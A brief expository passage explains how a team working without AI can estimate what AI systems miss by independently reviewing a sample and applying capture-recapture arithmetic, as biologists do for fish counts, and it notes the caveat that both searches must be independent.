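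A team without AI can check how much the AI systems miss by separately investigating the same group for perhaps one question in ten. Suppose the team finds 12 problems, the AI systems find 9, and 6 problems appear on both lists. Together they have found 15. Since the AI systems found half of the team's problems, they may have found about half of all there are, which would make the total 18 and leave 3 that nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If the same assumption shapes both searches, both will tend to miss the same problems, and the number still missing will be higher than 3.
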